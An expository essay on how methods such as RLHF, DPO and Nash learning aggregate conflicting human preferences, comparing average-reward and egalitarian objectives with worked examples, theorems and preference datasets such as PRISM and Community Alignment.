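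One question, answered by 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the third of the four options had the highest Borda score, although no political group ranked it first. The last option, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. The study counts questions for which a suitable change in sampling exists, so it doesn't show that an arbitrary change would have this effect one time in five. Survey answers are also a rough substitute for chatbot responses. The study does show that real disagreements are often close enough for the sampling to matter.

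Language models make the problem worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. If a model writes ten paraphrases of one reply and a single version of another, other responses are compared with the first reply much more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight when many others are similar to it. The developer must choose how to measure similarity, and that choice can change the rewards.

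### How much average reward the method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same precision β, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose up to half of the achievable average reward.

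The argument works by trapping the logistic curve between two straight lines. As the difference between a user's rewards for y and z rises from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing y rises from ½ to σ(β). The curve is steepest at the start, where its slope is β/4, so it lies below a line with that slope. It lies above the line that joins its two ends, whose slope is σ(β) − ½. For negative differences the picture is reversed. Since no reward is negative, it follows for every user that

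probability of choosing y − ½ ≤ (β/4) · r(y) − (σ(β) − ½) · r(z).

The right side contains no curve, so averaging it over users gives the same expression with average rewards:

P(y beats z) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · average(y) − (σ(β) − ½) · average(z).

If y beats z at least half the time, the left side is not negative, and therefore

average(z) / average(y) ≤ (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

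This factor is about 1.1 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues suggest that β = 4.6 is plausible, meaning that people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, and the factor is then about 2.3. It grows with β because people who choose very consistently reveal which response they prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it.

When each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of users get one point from a special response and nothing from any other, while the remaining 97.7% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 points from every other. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average reward is about 2.3 times that of the others. With many responses to choose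 from, any method will almost always miss it.

Standard training can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the factor, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, it is at least roughly β, which is twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis.

A limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy can make the loss exponential in β. In a version of the example with β = 10, there are three responses, e, f and g. Out of 10,000 users, 9,998 get 1 point from g, 0.1 from e and nothing from f. The other two get 1 point from f and nothing from e or g. The average reward of e is about 500 times that of f. If almost every recorded comparison involving e or f is against g, both nearly always lose. But f loses slightly less often, because the two users who like f almost always choose it, while the majority almost never choose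 e over g despite getting 0.1 points from e. The fitted reward is therefore higher for f than for e.

This would do no harm if the model could give g. But if the reference policy hardly ever produces g, the KL limit keeps g rare, so the model has to give e or f, and it gives f. The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that annotators compared and those that the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, so the exponential result is mainly a warning against training a model on comparisons of text very different from its own. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently.

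Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies on each person's scale. Adding a point to every reward would bring every ratio closer to 1 without changing which policy has the highest average. The exact figures therefore mean less than the differences between methods.

### Training as a game between policies

One method attains the unavoidable minimum. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses at once and predicts the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for the policy that solves

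max_π min_π′ P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to a response from π′. This is a game in which each player picks a policy and tries to produce the response people prefer. Both players have the same options, so the best policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

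In practice, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the first response beats the second. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, so the developer doesn't have to store all the earlier policies.

The method differs most from RLHF when majorities form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of people, each of which cares about only one pair of responses. The first type prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each comparison splits two-thirds to one-third, so every response loses to another. At the equilibrium, the model gives each response a third of the time. If one type becomes slightly rarer, these proportions shift slightly, whereas RLHF without a KL penalty switches to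 giving the same response every time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that social choice theorists had studied for decades. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it.

The equilibrium policy beats or ties with every other policy, including the one with the highest average reward. The inequality for two responses also holds for two policies, so the highest average reward can exceed the equilibrium policy's by at most the factor above, which is Gölz and colleagues' bound. The bound still holds under a KL limit, provided the limit applies to both players. It also holds however the developer samples the pairs, because the preference model learns about each pair separately instead of giving each response a score that depends on which others it was compared with.

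The guarantee is still only a limit on the worst case. In the summary example, the medium length beats both rivals, so Nash learning always gives it. Dividing those rewards by four and setting β = 4 leaves everyone's choices unchanged and puts the rewards between 0 and 1. The best possible average is then 1.33 times Nash learning's, below the limit of 2.07. In the 70–30 example with M = 1,000, Nash learning always gives the majority's favourite. If each type's worse option is worth 0 and the minority's favourite is worth 1, β is 1,000, the limit is 500 and the actual ratio is about 429. As *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* notes, the guarantee covers the population as a whole, not the groups within it.

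### Counting wins instead of fitting probabilities

*The Sign Estimator*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes a smaller change to standard training. It keeps a single reward function but looks for the one that agrees with as many individual choices between responses as possible, instead of trying to match how often each response wins. The number of agreements changes in jumps, which ordinary training methods can't handle, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve that gets steeper as training goes on.

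The method recovers the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that each pattern of deviations is as common as its exact opposite. Under symmetry, two responses with equal average rewards each win half the comparisons between them. Raising one response's average makes people more likely to choose it, so it wins more than half. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average. Standard training can still rank responses incorrectly under this assumption, because it fits overall win rates. In the running example with c at 90% of the sample, RLHF ranks b first, while the sign estimator ranks a first.

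When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method finds the right relative weights but not their overall size, which the developer can adjust through λ. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model that had read a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people compared pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Although their preferences were not symmetric, the method reduced the angle between the learned weights and the true average from 63° with standard training to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs on which the learned reward disagreed with the true average from about 13% to under 8%. The clustering algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF helped when it looked for two types, but less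 than the sign estimator did, and its results got worse with three or five. According to the summary of the conference version, predictions on real human-feedback datasets were also more accurate.

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption when tastes spread evenly around a middle. This assumption rules out a small group with intense feelings opposed by a large group with mild ones, which is the case where averaging and majority rule differ most. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator favours the majority's choice, as RLHF does. It corrects the errors that come from sampling and from fitting win rates, but it can't detect a minority that has more at stake.

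### Which complaints count against averaging

The next table shows what each approach chooses in three cases, without a KL penalty and with equal sampling of the responses.

| Case | Highest average | Standard training | Nash learning | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An option gives 70% of users 1 point and costs 30% of them 1,000 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Three lengths of summary | Short or long | Medium | Medium | Medium |
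| On every prompt, 55% want one answer and 45% the other, equally strongly | The majority's | The majority's | The majority's | Each half the time |

In the first case, standard training badly harms a minority that true averaging would protect, and the Pell Grant example has the same structure. Critics who cite such cases against RLHF are right, but a utilitarian can make the same complaint, which weakens one common argument for maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a shared reward model could leave the smaller group worse off than before training. That model ranked responses by something close to a Borda score, so this finding is not evidence against maximising the average of the groups' actual rewards.

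Defenders of the average also can't use Harsanyi's theorem to justify RLHF or DPO on pooled comparisons, because the resulting model doesn't maximise the sum that the theorem describes. Correcting the method wouldn't necessarily satisfy egalitarians. In the third case, the majority wins every prompt under true averaging as well as under Borda scores, so the egalitarian objection applies to both.

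To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know whether the people who lose a comparison lose a little or a lot. In general, the developer cannot learn this from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect.

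## What feedback would reveal the average or the worst-off

Preference datasets usually record two responses and which one somebody chose, but not which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from such anonymous records. A developer who wants to maximise average reward therefore needs richer data. Protecting the worst-served group also requires richer data, though not quite the same data.

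### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

The simplest version of the proof starts with types A and B from the running example and adds indifferent users, who get zero reward from any response, until the original users are one in k of the population. It then multiplies the original users' rewards by k. The average rewards of a, b and c stay at 8.0, 6.8 and 3.8, but users' choices become harder to tell from chance.

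| k | Indifferent users | a beats b | a beats c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73% | 81% |
| 10 | 90% | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 99% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.03% | 50.03% |

No method can be guaranteed to find the right order of the three responses more than one time in six, which is the success rate of guessing. Suppose such a method existed. The number of comparisons it needs may be large and may depend on the average rewards, but those don't change as k grows. For a large enough k, its data are practically the same as coin flips, so it must return the order a, b, c more than one time in six when its input is coin flips. The same argument applies to populations whose averages put the responses in any of the other five orders. But the six orders exclude one another, so they can't each have a probability above one in six.

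This proof relies on a few people with extremely strong feelings, but the problem remains when feelings are moderate. In the earlier example where 70% of users prefer one option by a single point, suppose the other 30% prefer the alternative by ten. The majority's option wins 51.2% of comparisons, the same share as if every user preferred it by about 0.05 points. The average favours the alternative by 2.3 points in the divided population but favours the majority's option in the uniform one, so a developer trying to maximise the average could not work out which to choose, even with unlimited data on this pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist whenever the relationship between rewards and choice probabilities is curved rather than straight.

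A developer can avoid this result by assuming that everyone cares equally strongly. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe each person by a list of weights on the features of a response, and require every list to have the same geometric length. Someone who cares a lot about humour must therefore care less about everything else. In their main analysis, they also assume that people always choose the response they prefer, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

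Under these conditions, one anonymous comparison per person reveals the average weights. Each comparison gives the difference in features between the two responses, with its sign reversed if the person chose the second. The average of this signed difference over questions of every kind points in the direction of that person's weights and has the same length for everyone. Averaging the signed differences over people, with one question each, therefore gives the population's average weights up to a known factor. The assumption rules out both steps of the impossibility proof, because nobody can be indifferent to everything and nobody's rewards can grow. It is another way of putting everyone on a common scale by convention.

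### Two answers from the same person

Without that assumption, the developer needs to know how much people differ. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone chose at random, or that half of the people firmly prefer each response. It could also mean that nobody had a preference and the form made them pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to separate these cases. Score a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. If Y₁ and Y₂ are two answers by the same person to the same question, then

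lasting disagreement = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])².

Lasting disagreement is the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. It is also twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If a population is evenly and firmly divided, two people picked at random disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so lasting disagreement is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%, so lasting disagreement is 0. A "no preference" button can distinguish random choice from having no preference, which repeated questions can't do.

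The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent given the person's tastes. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make disagreement look stronger than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data built to fit their assumptions.

Shirali and colleagues use the same kind of information to correct DPO. Let Δ_u be how much more reward type u gets from y than from z, and let Δ̄ be the average of these differences. DPO treats y's win rate as σ(Δ̄). A closer approximation adds a term for the variance:

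P(y beats z) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ_u),

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function and measures how sharply the curve bends. Anonymous data can't supply the variance with any of the usual estimation methods, but linked answers can:

Var(Δ_u) ≈ [ P(one person picks y twice) − P(y beats z)² ] / σ′(Δ̄)²,

where σ′ is the slope of the curve. Nobody actually has to answer the same question twice. The developer trains a model on pairs of different comparisons, each pair labelled by one person, and uses it to predict what would happen if someone saw the same comparison again.

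For example, suppose half of all users prefer y to z by two points and the other half are indifferent. The true average difference is 1, but y wins 69% of comparisons, so DPO infers a difference of 0.80. If a randomly chosen user compared the pair twice, they would pick y both times 51.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% if everyone had the same tastes. The corrected formula uses this gap to estimate a difference of about 1.01. This is much closer to the true average, but the gap is less than four percentage points, so the developer needs enough linked data to measure it accurately.

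A more basic limit of the correction is that variance measures how far people differ but not which side feels more strongly. If the variance is below 4 (with β = 1), the corrected formula for a single pair always favours the same response as ordinary DPO, only by a wider margin. The correction can still change the ranking of several responses, because that ranking depends on the size of each gap. But it offers little help when a small group has much more at stake than the majority.

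In a small simulation with three equally common types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, although responses on either side had a higher average reward. The corrected version favoured those responses. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes brought the policy even closer to the best one, which suggests that the approximation leaves out something important.

### A label from every type

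Suppose the developer knows the types, they are equally common, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that the pairs on which everyone agrees then reveal the average exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the odds that type u picks y over z are exp(Δ_u) to 1. The odds of a unanimous vote for y against a unanimous vote for z are the product of these, which is exp(Σ_u Δ_u). With n types, therefore,

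P(all pick y, given that they agree) = σ(nΔ̄).

The developer can train with DPO's usual loss on only the unanimous pairs, after multiplying the difference in reward by n. With enough data, this consensus loss produces the policy that maximises average reward.

In the earlier example of three summary lengths, the short summary has a higher average than the medium one, but the medium one wins 50.3% of ordinary comparisons between them. Among unanimous votes, the short summary wins 73%. A unanimous vote for the medium summary requires the vote of type 2, which prefers the short one by three points and rarely votes against it. A strong preference therefore works almost like a veto, so the results of unanimous votes depend on how strong preferences are.

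But only 9% of votes between the short and medium summaries are unanimous, and under 2% of those between short and long. The method discards all the others, and unanimity becomes rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types and people follow the Bradley–Terry model, any loss that leads to the right policy must also ignore every pair with a disagreement. They assume that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give those responses. How often votes split depends on how the rewards are divided between the types, which can change while the average stays the same.

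Shirali and colleagues also tried the consensus loss in their Llama-3-8B experiment, with the same three types of simulated user. The table shows how often each trained model ranked a test pair in the same order as the true average reward.

| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

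Both methods improved by 4.3 percentage points, or 368 more test pairs. To build the second dataset, the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so they didn't have to discard any pairs. A developer could not do this cheaply with real annotators, and the test doesn't measure the cost. Even with unanimous votes, DPO remained well behind the ordinary reward model.

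Training the policy directly wastes the labels on which the types disagree. A developer who first trains a separate reward model for each type can use every label. The developer then averages the models' scores, weighted by population share, uses the average to relabel the comparisons, and runs ordinary DPO on the result. Shirali and colleagues recommend this as the practical solution when the developer can learn each type's rewards. It requires more training and storage, and a way to discover the types if the developer doesn't already know them.

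Separate reward models also make the choice between objectives depend much less on data. A developer can use the same models to apply minimax regret or to set a floor on each type's gain over the reference policy.

### Indifferent, divided or always losing

Egalitarians need to know how a policy distributes reward among people, and two populations with the same average reward can have very different distributions. In the earlier example of a persistent minority, the same 55% of users wanted one answer and the other 45% wanted the alternative on each of 1,000 prompts. In a second population with the same split on every prompt, each person's side could instead be random and independent of their side on other prompts. If the model always follows the majority, everyone in the second population gets about 550 points, whereas 55% of the first population get 1,000 and the rest get nothing.

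A utilitarian would follow the majority in both populations. Someone who follows maximin would do so only in the second, because giving each side its favourite half of the time there would lower everyone's total to about 500. Anonymous comparisons are identical in the two populations, but answers from the same person to two different prompts distinguish them, because 45% of people are on the losing side both times in the first population and only about 20% in the second.

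The same difficulty arises within a single prompt. In the earlier case, half of all users rank three answers from shortest to longest and the other half rank them in reverse. Suppose each step is worth three points, and that a second population doesn't care about length. Every length has the same average reward in both populations, but in the divided one the short and long answers each leave half of the users at least three points below the other half, while the medium answer does not.

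| What the developer records | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| Long beats medium, one answer per person | 50% | 50% |
| Same person gives the same answer twice | 50% | 91% |
| Medium chosen from all three lengths | 33% | 5% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a population of exact opposites like this to prove that asking each person to choose once between two responses can't reveal how tastes are distributed, however many people take part. Asking them to choose among three can reveal it, because people on both sides pass over the compromise when their favourite is also available. That result relies on a theorem about models of consumer choice that econometricians proved in 2012. The theorem requires that rewards be weighted sums of known features, that extreme weights not be too common, and that the responses shown vary widely and not depend on the person's tastes.

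Knowing the distribution of tastes is much easier than knowing each person's tastes. To work out one user's weights from two-way choices, a developer would need at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model could have thousands.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested two-way and three-way choices in an experiment with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice. For the two opposites, the best of the trained policies predicted choices correctly 58.4% of the time after three-way training, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after two-way training. For the third personality, three-way training did slightly worse (63.4% against 65.1%). Policies trained on plentiful data with known personalities reached 71% to 77%. Three-way choices evidently help, but they left most of the gap between what the algorithm learned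 and what is possible in theory. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

Two linked comparisons can replace one three-way choice. In the model where everyone cares equally, Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the entire distribution of weights, whereas one comparison can't even reveal its variance. They extend the results for linked comparisons to people who sometimes choose the worse response. One graded comparison, in which people also say whether their preference is strong, is enough too. With this information, a developer can approximately maximise Nash welfare, or maximise the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The second objective is a crude form of egalitarianism, since it penalises a response for an unusually high reward as well as for an unusually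 low one.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, rewards follow a bell curve across people, and people who like one response may also tend to like certain others. These correlations could identify a group that repeatedly loses. If all responses have the same average reward, every two-way comparison splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so two-way comparisons can't reveal the correlations. Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals both the averages and the correlations.

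But Cherapanamjeri and colleagues can recover the rewards only relative to each person's average over all the responses, so even three-way choices don't reveal the reward levels that maximin requires.

### How long people take to choose

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and recording how long they take requires no extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses these times to estimate the average from one anonymous choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly, but drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the difference in reward, v. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, +b for one response or −b for the other. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv),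 so ignoring the times gives the Bradley–Terry model with a precision of 2b.

The method gives each choice a weight that depends on the time t it took, then averages the results, counting choices of the second response as negative. Only one smooth weighting makes this average correct for every mixture of preferences. With b = 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one after 0.5 units has a weight of 1, and one after 2 units has almost no weight. For quick answers, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b.

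This avoids the impossibility result because the people whose rewards grow by a factor of k would also answer almost instantly. But these people become rare as k grows, and each of their answers has a very large weight, so the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to k. Response times can also help egalitarians tell a divided population from an indifferent one. With β = 1, the divided population in the table would take about 40% less time on average to choose between the long and medium answers than the indifferent population would.

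The method performed well on simulated choices and on real choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. It came close to the accuracy of a version that knew the threshold in advance, while a method that used only the choices had a fixed error that more data didn't remove. Nobody has yet shown that it works for chatbot responses, and the standard datasets for training language models don't record times.

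Comparing two long answers is also very different from choosing between two sums of money, because most of the time is spent reading, and that depends on the text's length and the reader's skill. The researchers discuss adjusting for time not spent deciding, but their main method assumes everyone has the same threshold. A careful person with a higher threshold would take longer and so seem to care less, while an annotator who hurries to earn more would seem to care a great deal. Anyone who knew about the weighting could also gain influence by clicking quickly.

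### Which objective the data favour

One comparison per person reveals the average weights only if everyone cares equally overall, and it doesn't reveal how widely people differ even then. This gives the average a small advantage, but the assumption also removes much of the average's appeal, because it rules out one user having more at stake than another across all the questions the model faces.

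Most of this advantage disappears once each person answers two questions and the answers are linked, which need not be expensive. Annotators usually label many pairs anyway, so a developer could attach a random code to each annotator's answers without storing a name. A developer who discards the link between a person's answers can't then argue that egalitarian aims are impractical because nobody can measure how people differ.

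Even with linked data, egalitarians still lack reward levels, and the rewards of small groups are hard to estimate. Suppose a developer overestimates the reward of a group that makes up 1% of users by one point. The error changes the average by only 0.01, but it can change the minimum by a full point if that group is the worst off. Averaging is less sensitive to such errors, unless the small group has so much at stake that its rewards dominate the average too.

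These are reasons to collect more data from small groups, and they don't make it less important to treat those groups well. A developer can recruit extra annotators from a group that needs protection, then weight their answers down to the group's true share when calculating the average. This works only if the developer has decided in advance which groups to look for.

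## Who the people are and how far they disagree

Before a developer can recruit extra annotators from a neglected group, it has to decide whose preferences count, how to divide those people into types and how much weight each type gets. In the formula for average reward, Σ_u p(u) R(π; u), the sum covers everyone whose preferences count, u is a type and p(u) is its weight. Maximin and minimax regret need no weights, but they are more sensitive than the average to how the developer divides people into types.

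### Annotators, users and everyone affected

Annotators supply the comparisons, users talk to the finished model, and a wider public, including people who never use it, lives with the consequences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that ideally everyone the system affects should have a say. Since a developer can't ask them all, the paper suggests selecting a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Other people would have to speak for small children and animals.

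In practice, annotators usually stand in for everyone. Gârbacea contrasts the few thousand people who label data with the billions who use the models, and notes that existing datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

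Standard training weights each type of user by its share of the comparisons, rather than its share of users. Suppose type B makes up 20% of users in the running example but supplies 60% of the data. Its weight is then triple its share of users, without anyone having chosen this. Even a method that learned every reward perfectly and then averaged over the data would score a, b and c at 4.0, 4.4 and 3.4. It would choose b, although a has the highest average among users.

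A developer might also weight people unequally on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who copy one another's opinions. Either would violate anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter who holds which preferences. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that democratic norm should apply to training an AI model. Anonymity seems easier to give up when annotators are checking facts than when they are expressing tastes.

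In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters whose ratings are used to choose a model. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the responses. They then drew random groups from a sample of Americans matched to the census, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups more often picked a worse model. The models chosen by groups of 100 men suited the American sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. The models chosen by groups of 100 white people suited the sample as a whole at least as well as the mixed groups' choices, but left non-white participants worse off, a loss that the average alone would not show.

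### Splitting and merging groups

No two people have exactly the same reward function, so a developer who groups people into types always merges people who differ. Suppose type B consists of two groups of equal size, B1 and B2, whose rewards average to B's original 0, 2 and 3.

| Response | A (80%) | B1 (10%) | B2 (10%) | Average | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8 |
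| b | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6.8 | 1 | 7 |
| c | 4 | 8 | −2 | 3.8 | −2 | 6 |

If B is treated as one group, maximin picks c and minimax regret picks b. Splitting B in two swaps these choices, even though nobody's rewards change. Response c looked best for B because its average reward of 3 hid that half the group would rather have almost anything else. Response b's regret for B looked small because the average hid how much B1 wants c.

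Response a has the highest average whether B is counted as one group or two, because each half of B keeps its own share of the population. If the developer weighted every group equally instead, responses a and b would tie with two groups, and b would win with three.

A developer can therefore change what an egalitarian rule chooses by redrawing the groups. If all users form one group, maximin and minimax regret both pick the response with the highest average reward. If every user is a separate group, maximin picks the response whose worst-off user gets the highest reward. Saying that a model "protects the worst-off group" means little unless the developer defines the groups.

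### Demographic groups or inferred types

The developer could define groups in advance by facts such as age or country, or collect feedback first and then group people who make similar choices. The methods that Chakraborty, Chidambaram and their colleagues tested take the second approach.

Demographic groups are often a poor guide to what their members want. In a 2024 poll of young Malaysians cited in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. Ethnicity and region clearly matter, but a reward function based on the majority view among Malays would misrepresent about a quarter of them. Kirk and colleagues found that very different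 people sometimes asked nearly identical questions; for example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when the question was the same.

Inferred types fit preferences better by design, but they are unnamed. Nobody can tell whether a given cluster contains most of the disabled users, so nobody can object on its behalf. The number of clusters is also usually treated as a technical setting, although the example of B1 and B2 shows that it can change which response the model gives. A developer could combine the two approaches by learning rewards from inferred types and then checking how the resulting policy treats demographic groups that people have reason to worry about. Kirk and colleagues could not have noticed the loss to non-white participants without demographic information.

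### Wishes to harm others

Some users want things that no model should give them. Suppose one user in a thousand would get 10 points from instructions for poisoning a neighbour, and the other users, who never ask, get nothing either way. If only users' rewards count, giving the instructions is better than refusing under both average reward and minimax regret, and no worse under maximin.

Counting everyone affected solves much of the problem, because the calculation then includes the neighbour's loss. If that loss is large enough, the model refuses under all three rules. But the poisoner's wish still counts, and under the average rule, enough people who enjoyed cruelty could outweigh one victim. Harsanyi rejected that result, and in later work he left malice, envy and similar preferences out of the sum. He argued that a hostile person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part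 of that person's preferences does not.

A developer can do the same by giving harmful responses no more reward than a refusal, while still counting the same user's preferences about recipes or prose. This matters most for egalitarian rules, because otherwise a type whose strongest wishes the model always refused could easily count as the worst off or as having the largest regret.

It is hard to decide which feedback to exclude. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there are limits to "legitimate" feedback, and their examples are much less clear than poisoning. Some participants want a chatbot that seems human, despite evidence that this can harm users. Others want a model that argues against "woke" opinions, while many people would prefer a neutral one. A rule against wishes to hurt others would not exclude either group. A developer that excluded them anyway would be imposing its own views about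 what is good for people.

### How much people disagree

How much the choice between maximising average reward and protecting the worst-served group matters depends on how far people's preferences diverge. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people agreed about them. But reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread across the scale.

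Participants also disagreed about the models. For each opening message, they saw responses from up to four randomly chosen models. In the American sample, even the most popular model would win only 45% of four-way contests, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kirk and colleagues deliberately encouraged disagreement in PRISM by asking each participant for two conversations about their values, two about a controversial subject and two about anything at all. The evidence is also dated, since the models are from 2023 and were instructed to keep their answers to about 50 words.

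Zhang and colleagues ran a larger survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One response was a language model's ordinary answer. The researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balance between them. For 70% of the prompts, the scale came from research on global differences in values and ran either from traditional to secular values or from valuing security to valuing self-expression.

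In every country, people's average positions clustered around the balanced answer, with substantial numbers in all four corners, rather than splitting into two hostile camps. Some of the spread is noise, because each person's position on the two scales rests on at most about 14 choices. But noise can't explain why, when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

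This affects what developers can learn from preference data, because they usually ask people to compare model-written responses. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. If an answer never appears in the comparisons, no method can measure how much a group wants it. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers then trained models towards each set of values, with another language model as judge. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely changed the models' behaviour, but after fine-tuning on the more varied responses, the judge preferred the models' answers to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time.

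They used this technique to build Community Alignment, the dataset on which Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors.

| | Anthropic's older dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

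At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single question. The dataset also links each person's answers, and these two features together provide much of the information that anonymous comparisons lack.

### When one answer suits everyone

People who prefer different responses may still be content with the same one. Chua and colleagues tested this in Malaysia by letting 20 participants accept as many responses as they liked. Each of 107 prompts about local issues went to three participants. This gave 321 preference events, each of which was one person's verdict on the three responses to a prompt.

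| Responses accepted | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2% |
| One | 90 | 28% |
| Two | 140 | 44% |
| All three | 85 | 26% |

People accepted more than one response in 70% of events. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A single-winner rule would keep only one of these responses, and Chua and colleagues call the discarded ones a "hidden consensus". That term overstates the result. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each verdict had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The 79% figure is therefore evidence that people were easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed about which responses were good. The sample is also tiny, and the models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers on sensitive subjects.

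The study still suggests that forced choices can hide possible agreement. One of its examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, dates from 1963. If an annotator must choose between the two dates, one side wins and the other loses, but an answer that explains both could satisfy everyone.

A response that everybody accepts would resolve the dispute between the objectives if acceptability were all that mattered. With acceptable responses scored 1 and unacceptable ones 0, it would have the highest possible average and minimum, and nobody would have any regret. But people usually care which acceptable response they get. If both types in the running example accept anything worth at least two points to them, both accept b, but a still has the highest average and c the highest minimum. The three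 rules are certain to agree only if one response is best for every type, or close enough to best that the remaining differences don't matter.

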